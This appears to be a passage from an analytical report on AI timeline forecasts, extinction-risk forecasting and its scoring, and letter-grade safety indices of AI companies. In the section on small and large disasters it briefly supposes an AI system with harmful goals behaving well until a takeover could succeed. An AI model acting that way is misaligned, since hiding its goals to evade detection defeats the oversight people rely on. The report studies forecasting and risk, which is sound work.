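These results support the authors' shared forecast of SAR in 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence and depend heavily on METR's estimate or on figures from inside Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, though the authors want one. If governments or companies follow their advice and SAR arrives later, that won't count against the forecast.

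The team gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. That range includes 50%, so "AGI in 2027" would be a poor summary of the update. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of SAR in 2027 is a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

News stories can add another kind of date, the early end of a forecast. Nine days after the update, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Someone with a median of 2040 could agree with that.

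### Why a median moves

A change in a median is most informative when it follows from new evidence about AI. The METR report is a good example, because the forecasters had written down in advance how unlikely they thought such a result was. Similarly, Lifland moved his median from 2060 to about 2050 in July 2022, after AI did much better on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test than he and other forecasters had expected.

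Some changes come from revisions to the model instead. In July 2025 Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because the team had corrected its timelines model, and in November it moved to 2035 because of early results from a new one. A better model is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast, but the revision reflects the forecasters' earlier mistakes and doesn't necessarily give an official evidence that AI has slowed down.

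The same model can also move people in opposite directions. Lifland's median fell from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the "AI 2027" timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. Two months later, Kokotajlo's rose from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he found one of the arguments behind that model convincing. Their medians had moved closer together, but a newspaper could have reported either change as a trend in expert opinion.

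Even then, neither of them simply adopts a model's output. In January 2026 Lifland's estimate for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the new model's, and his estimate for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out some ways automation speeds up progress. He also attributes his mid-2024 move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

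Changes of definition are easier to miss. One of the largest shifts in Kokotajlo's timeline was from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. But Lifland reconstructed the 2050 figure from a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz lists these as different kinds of timeline, along with the dates of a visible AI takeover and of everyone's death. Some of the 20-year drop may therefore come from the change in definition.

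The project's definition of SAR has changed too. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, published with the scenario, required a single system to match the best human AI researcher at the job, work faster and be cheap enough for a company to run in large numbers. The November 2026 version compares whole teams. A company might prefer a huge number of fast AI researchers to a human team before any one of them could match the best human at everything, so the newer milestone could come first. Kokotajlo's medians are also for different milestones. His January median of December 2030 was for AGI, his April median of mid-2028 was for an Automated Coder, and his November median of 2027 was for SAR.

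A median can also move just because time passes. In the earlier example with a mode of 2027, suppose 2026 and 2027 both pass without the milestone. The forecaster rules out those years and rescales the other probabilities, which moves the median from 2029 to the end of 2030 without a change in any other belief. A median that keeps moving later is therefore not in itself a sign of bad forecasting.

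A sudden jump, by contrast, may only mean that forecasters were slow to notice something. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." His reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

Forecasters could avoid several of these problems by repeating the same question with the same deadline. Before the November update, a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028. His probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%, though. In November the team put that probability at 35% or more.

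## Forecasting records and the dispute over using the figures in policy

People can check forecasts of AI progress within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the figures in their scenario with what happened and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate was 75%. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, which is one reason critics want governments to ignore such forecasts.

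### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a forecast's squared error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better by saying 50% every time. A low average requires calibration, meaning that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

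Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If people survive, an observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should trust the second only slightly more, by about 52 to 48, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. Their Brier scores, 0.01 and 0.0001, would make the second forecaster look far better than that. The result would also come ten years too late to inform decisions made in 2026.

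People can score forecasts of smaller disasters, but they need many forecasts to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 20 questions about unlikely and unrelated disasters, and one says 1% every time while the other says 5%. If the true probability is 5%, there is still a 36% chance that none of the disasters happens and the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. If it is 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one happens and the second forecaster gets the better score. When 5% is correct, the better forecaster needs more than 300 questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

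*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and both know the true probability of every event. One of them never gives a probability below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion questions to tell from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

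The figure of a trillion assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the two sets of questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough, and only about 1,000 of those help tell the forecasters apart, because the two agree whenever the true chance is above 1%. The original conclusion still holds after this correction, because nobody could write 1,000 independent questions about rare AI disasters and wait for the answers.

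### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants wrote out their reasons, worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accuracy.

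For questions that ran past 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities that AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

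The experts' median for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but for 2030 it is 200 times as high. The experts also disagreed among themselves, and the middle half of their answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a wider range than the gap between the two groups' medians.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, which is easier when nobody will learn the answer for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

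The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained about arguing in slow written threads, and one recalled often waiting over a week for feedback from a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, where worry about AI is common, while only 9% of the superforecasters had.

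People with high reciprocal scores, meaning those who were good at predicting other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This would be a reason to prefer the low figures only if skill at predicting other people's forecasts carried over to predicting the future. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

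### How the short-term questions turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI progress surprised forecasters most. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
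| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by saying 50% every time.

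The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the full set of questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting fast technological progress would explain why the experts did better on AI and worse on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

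Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

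The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the fact that the experts were more accurate about the pace of AI doesn't imply that they are closer to the truth about extinction. Most of the disagreement would also remain if the superforecasters accepted that they had been badly wrong about that pace. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, supposing that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% for the same people in the tournament, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%.

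### The expert panel and the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

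In September 2026 the institute added forecasts by AI models through the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project involving Tetlock mentioned earlier. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) presents these forecasts. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026), and the process repeats weekly.

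| Median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

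Experts in 2026 gave a risk figure for 2100 that was less than half the one experts gave in 2022, although AI had advanced much faster than expected in between. The simplest explanation is that the two panels were made up of different people. The drop behind a headline such as "experts halve their estimate of AI risk" would probably reflect that change in membership.

The AI models' estimates were closer to those of the worried experts of 2022. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, which is a good reason to take AI forecasts seriously on the kinds of question in the test. The result is weak evidence about catastrophes in 2050, for the same reason that the superforecasters' own records are. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the models search the web, they can easily find the human forecasts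 in the table, so their median is not an independent estimate. Harford reported a slightly lower figure for 2050, perhaps because of the weekly updates.

### From small disasters to large ones

AIRO's forecasts cover losses of increasing size, up to a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might well learn something from them about the larger ones.

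Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to end civilisation will arrive. To do the same for AI, suppose that AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once every ten years on average. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is nearly a million times larger, or about six tenfold steps. If disasters become three times rarer with each step, one that large has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening in any year. If they become ten times rarer, the chance is 1 in 10 million. A few years of data on smaller disasters would show whether forecasters had the starting rate right, and perhaps the rate of decline as well.

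The extrapolation assumes that small and large disasters have the same kind of cause. That is true of asteroids, but a faulty AI system that shuts down a power grid may have little in common with an AI takeover. An AI system with harmful goals would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so there might be no small takeovers to count. Small disasters could also make large ones less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill 10% of humanity.

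Counting financial damage as well as deaths complicates the comparison further. An event can reach one of AIRO's rungs by killing 100,000 people or by doing $220 billion of damage, which values a life at $2.2 million. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count. The expert panel answered a similar question about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%, although the superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022. Accurate forecasts of such events would show that someone understands AI accidents and crime, but they would not settle the dispute over extinction, which concerns events several rungs higher.

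Even the near-term questions need careful wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreigners' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out.

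### The case against using the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to people making such forecasts as an academic exercise. Their reason is that a government has to be able to explain why it is imposing a burden on people. Unlike someone picking a horse for the Kentucky Derby, a government that bans companies from publishing their AI models owes people a reason, especially since the companies and their users would bear most of the burden.

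They argue that forecasters cannot give adequate reasons for their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers have crashed, but nothing like human extinction from AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as a **reference class**, a set of comparable past events. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

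A tested theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as physics does for large asteroids, but AI risk has no such theory. Researchers are trying to model narrower harms. They break a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out the questions this field still has to answer, so the complaint about the lack of theory is still fair two years later.

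The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons people gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They think a good record in forecasting geopolitics is no more reason to trust someone's forecast of AI extinction than a good record in forecasting elections is to believe someone who announces that aliens are about to land.

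The resolved questions have since strengthened this point, because forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no relation to their views on risk. But they have weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters usually beat subject experts. In the tournament, the two groups tied overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

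They also argue that the published figures are probably too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, but their argument about scoring is weaker. They say it is rational to report the high end of one's range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts 0% on something that happens. But the best answer under that score is the mean of the range, as they concede in a footnote. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5% and bet at those odds.

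### Cruxes, accountability and implicit numbers

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that numbers help people find out why they disagree. In the reply's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%. The two updates show that they disagreed about the attack as well as about extinction.

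Your numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise your estimate to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times what you said at the start. The mistake helps the argument, though, because nobody could have found it if you had only said "very unlikely".

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the idea of finding such **cruxes** (questions whose answers would change people's minds) in 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. Neither side moved much, and the answer to one of the best questions they found should close only about 5% of the gap. For *Conditional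 Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 24 people to produce 75 more informative questions. Numbers do expose cruxes, but the largest ones seem to concern things that nobody will know for decades.

The Metaculus employee's argument about accountability has a similar limit, because nobody has shown that forecasters' records on other questions can tell us whose extinction estimate to trust. When newspapers disagreed over whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the site's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022. The invasion came 13 days later, so people could judge that forecast within three months. People can also hold forecasters to account for what they say about AI progress, and anyone who gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2% chance should explain why.

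In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares tracking beliefs about risk to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Asking the same people repeatedly would at least show when their opinions change. Unlike long-range forecasts of existential risk, however, inflation forecasts can be checked within a year or so.

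The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by declining to give a number. In the earlier example of a safety programme that costs $1,000 per person and removes a hundredth of the risk, refusing to buy it makes sense only if the risk is below 1%. A government that refuses is acting as if it believed this, whether or not anyone says so. Its refusal is still a judgement about the risk, although it implies only an upper limit, which is higher if officials think the programme works less well.

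Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but as a general rule it excludes any precaution that is worthwhile only if the danger is real, which is true of most insurance. They also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. This seems right, because their prediction about restrictions also has no reference class or tested theory behind it.

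Their demand for public reasons is much harder to meet. An official can't justify barring a company from publishing its model just by citing a median expert estimate of 3%, particularly when the middle half of those experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The official would have to describe how the harm could happen, what evidence supports each step and how much the restriction would help. Governments have asked for this kind of work before without a long record of past cases. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the United States has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The resulting prices would be uncertain too, but insurers have to specify what an attack would destroy before they can price it.

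## Composite indices and company grades

People who grade AI companies judge what the companies have already published and done. Unlike insurers pricing a hypothetical attack, they mostly don't have to guess how likely an event is, but they do have to decide what to count and how much each item matters.

### Building an index

In October 2023, shortly before a summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 practices for leading AI companies, and six companies released their safety policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues checked the policies against the practices. They gave a company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it didn't meet. Then they divided the total by the maximum of 84 and converted the percentages to letter grades, from an A for 90% or more to an F for less than 50%.

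Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. A "maybe" earns one point, half as much as a clear success. One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so a single "maybe" separates Google DeepMind from OpenAI. A company that might be following all 42 practices would get 50%, the same as one that clearly followed 21 and none of the others. The researchers published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores and see the effect on the totals.

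The standard guide to building composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It divides the work into ten steps, several of which involve choices that can change the result.

**Scaling** puts indicators with different units on a common scale. A popular method subtracts the lowest value from each company's value and divides by the range:

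scaled score = (x − min) / (max − min).

If an index rescales results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, three companies that pass 96%, 97% and 98% of the tests on a safety benchmark get 0, 0.5 and 1, which stretches a trivial difference across the whole scale.

**Weighting** determines how much each indicator counts. The European Commission handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this includes equal weights, which most indices use. If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, equal weighting counts it twice.

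The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average, which allows **compensation**, meaning that a high score on one indicator can offset a low score on another. In the handbook's main example, a United Nations index of technological achievement, Finland scores 74 overall and Japan 70. Japan scores 100 for patents and Finland only 19, but Finland does much better on internet use and university enrolment.

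With a geometric mean, a high score makes up for less of a low one than it does with an ordinary average. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Raising either score by 10 adds 5 to the ordinary average. Under the geometric mean, raising the 10 adds about 12 and raising the 90 adds less than 2, so a company has a much stronger reason to fix its worst problem. An index builder who thinks nothing should make up for a serious failure can use the lowest score alone.

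The handbook's main safeguard is **sensitivity analysis**, in which the builder recalculates the index many times with different indicators, scales, weights and ways of combining them, and reports how far each rank moves. A company's first place is well supported if it holds in almost every version, but an official rank of fifth is much less reliable if the company ranges from third to seventh.

### The AI Safety Index

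For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June. Most of it was public, but five of the nine companies also answered a survey. The institute sorted its 37 indicators into six domains, and seven reviewers graded whole domains instead of single indicators. Each reviewer could decide which indicators in a domain mattered most, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then took the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

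| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
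| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's D+ in this domain is worth 1.3 points and its B+ for information sharing is worth 3.3, so the two average 2.3, a C+. In that average, the company's openness about its present products offsets its weak plans for controlling future ones. A company with an A in every other domain and an F in existential safety would score 3.33 overall, a B+.

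Averaging across the domains means that high scores offset low ones, but the reviewers did not have to let this happen within a domain. They gave xAI an F for current harms, where they criticised the company over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Under a fixed formula, good results on eight other indicators might have offset this. Because the reviewers used their own judgement instead, nobody outside the panel can tell how much any indicator counted.

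The next table shows how much the results depend on the institute's choices. The columns marked with an asterisk were calculated for this report from the published scores and letter grades. "Half weight" means existential safety counts for 50% and the other five domains for 10% each.

| | Published score and grade | Nearest letter* | Average of domain letters* | Existential safety at half weight* | Weakest domain* |
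|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66, C+ | B- | 2.55 | 2.05 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | C+ | 2.10 | 1.78 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01, C | C | 1.95 | 1.57 | D |
| Meta | 1.32, D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 0.63 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88, D- | D | 0.57 | 0.34 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87, D- | D | 0.68 | 0.41 | F |
| xAI | 0.65, F | D- | 0.45 | 0.27 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47, F | D- | 0.23 | 0.14 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33, F | F | 0.12 | 0.07 | F |

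The letter grades depend heavily on how the scores are rounded. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute evidently rounds down. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and leave one failing company instead of three. It would also contradict the headline of eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Rounding down is a reasonable convention, but the institute doesn't always follow it. The results section of the institute's full report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, while the table beneath lists it as a C.

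The domain letters look rounded down, which would explain why averaging them gives every company a lower score than its published one. An F can stand for any score below 0.7. Averaging the letters also reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but their published scores differ by only 0.01, so their order means very little.

The order of the top four depends much less on the weights. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. No choice of weights can reverse that order if the overall scores are calculated from the letter grades alone. However, the institute says OpenAI leads on risk assessment, so its unrounded score there must be slightly above Anthropic's, and OpenAI could come first if that domain had nearly all the weight. Giving existential safety half the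 weight lowers Anthropic's overall score from 2.55 to 2.05 but leaves it in first place.

Further down, weights matter more. If current harms counted for half, Alibaba Cloud (1.09) and Z.ai (1.02) would both overtake Meta (0.91).

Scoring each company by its weakest domain lowers Anthropic's grade from C+ to D+ and gives six companies an F. This rule suits someone who thinks a company without a plan for controlling superhuman AI is unsafe whatever else it does well. It is useless for choosing among the bottom six, whereas the ordinary average at least shows that Meta does more than Mistral.

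A full sensitivity analysis would also vary the reviewers, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One reviewer could easily have changed a headline grade. If six people graded a domain and one had marked OpenAI a full letter higher, the company's overall score would have risen by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

### What the grades measure

The European Commission handbook warns against mixing inputs with outputs in an index meant to measure performance. The AI Safety Index combines written policies, research, test results, real incidents and disclosure. All of these bear on whether a company behaves responsibly, but a company can do well on one and badly on another. Reviewers found that several companies' records on whistleblowing did not match their policies. Meta, for instance, had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising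 it.

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public evidence and admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A secretive company can therefore lose marks in all six domains, not just information sharing. Some credit may also count twice, because reviewers gave companies without a safety framework a little credit for signing general commitments, which is also an indicator under information sharing. Another indicator in that domain is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

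The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has little information on how well they protect their models from theft. It says it probably understates harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots, because it relies on safety benchmarks and documented incidents. eWEEK reasonably concludes that the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

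Editions are also hard to compare. Future of Life Institute reviewers graded seven companies in summer 2025 and nine a year later. The latest edition kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, joined the panel. Any of these changes could alter a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same.

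OpenAI's grade has a downward arrow because it fell from C+ to C, but the lower grade is due to rounding. Its score was only 0.03 below the 2.31 it received in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to dismiss. The new incidents indicator may explain part of it, and another part may be that xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

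A steady grade can hide changes too. Anthropic got a C+ both times, although it had weakened its promise to pause development if its AI became too dangerous. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". To separate changes in companies from changes in the index, the same reviewers would have to regrade the winter's evidence under the new rules. Comparing the 35 shared indicators wouldn't work, because reviewers didn't grade them separately.

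### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers narrower ground in more detail. The researchers, from the research non-profit SaferAI, assessed only the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They scored each document on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0% if the document doesn't mention it and 100% if the company meets it to the highest possible standard, with five possible scores in between. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

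Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, which helps explain the low scores. A company that copied the best written practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would get 51%. Anthropic's score is two-thirds of this "peer ceiling". The ceiling is a good addition to a raw score because it shows how much of the shortfall a company could fix by copying its competitors.

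Stelling and colleagues also publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can see where it lost marks and dispute the result. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and selected comments, but not the individual grades.

The detail also lets readers test the ranking. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on treatment and governance. OpenAI would come first if the weight on governance were cut from 25% to less than about 19% and the other groups shared the rest equally. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, but without governance both average 23.3%.

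Stelling and colleagues score whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well even if its danger thresholds were far too high to identify a dangerous model. They note that xAI promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. That help makes G42's rank less impressive but doesn't prove bias, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice should do well on SaferAI's criteria.

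AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of company behaviour. It weights each criterion by its importance to safety and by how much it reveals about a company. Stein-Perlman (2025) says the scores and weights are largely judgement calls and tells visitors, "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked why the site had so many numbers. The reply was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. That is a fair question about any weighted average, because a company could score 37% by doing 37% of the important things perfectly or by doing all of them badly, and it would need very different advice in each case. The written entries for each criterion show which one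 applies, so it makes sense to prefer them to the score.

### Whether the rankings agree

Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment, and four of them were in the 2023 review.

| | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Its safety frameworks grade | SaferAI, 2025 | Rapid review, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 82% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 75% |
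| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 48% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | not included |

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI rank the five companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about 4% of the time. The scores themselves differ much more. Anthropic's fall from 82% to 34% reflects a stricter standard, so a journalist who put the two figures on one chart would wrongly show a collapse in safety.

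Some of the agreement comes from overlap between the rankings. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for the safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research for part of the existential safety domain. Stein-Perlman also co-authored the 2023 review. As with correlated forecasters, three rankings that share evidence provide less information than three independent ones.

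Assessments disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues, who attribute the disagreement mainly to what each assessment covers. Meta's document describes possible disasters and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's uses more evasive wording. Other assessments also count research and documentation of models, where they rate Google DeepMind higher. Coverage can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the institute's reviewers also rated Google DeepMind higher on safety frameworks alone. These reviewers used SaferAI's indicators but made their own judgements, and they saw newer versions of the documents.

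Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement for corporate sustainability ratings, which investors use to compare companies' environmental and social records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. They attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same things differently, 38% to including different things and 6% to giving them different weights.

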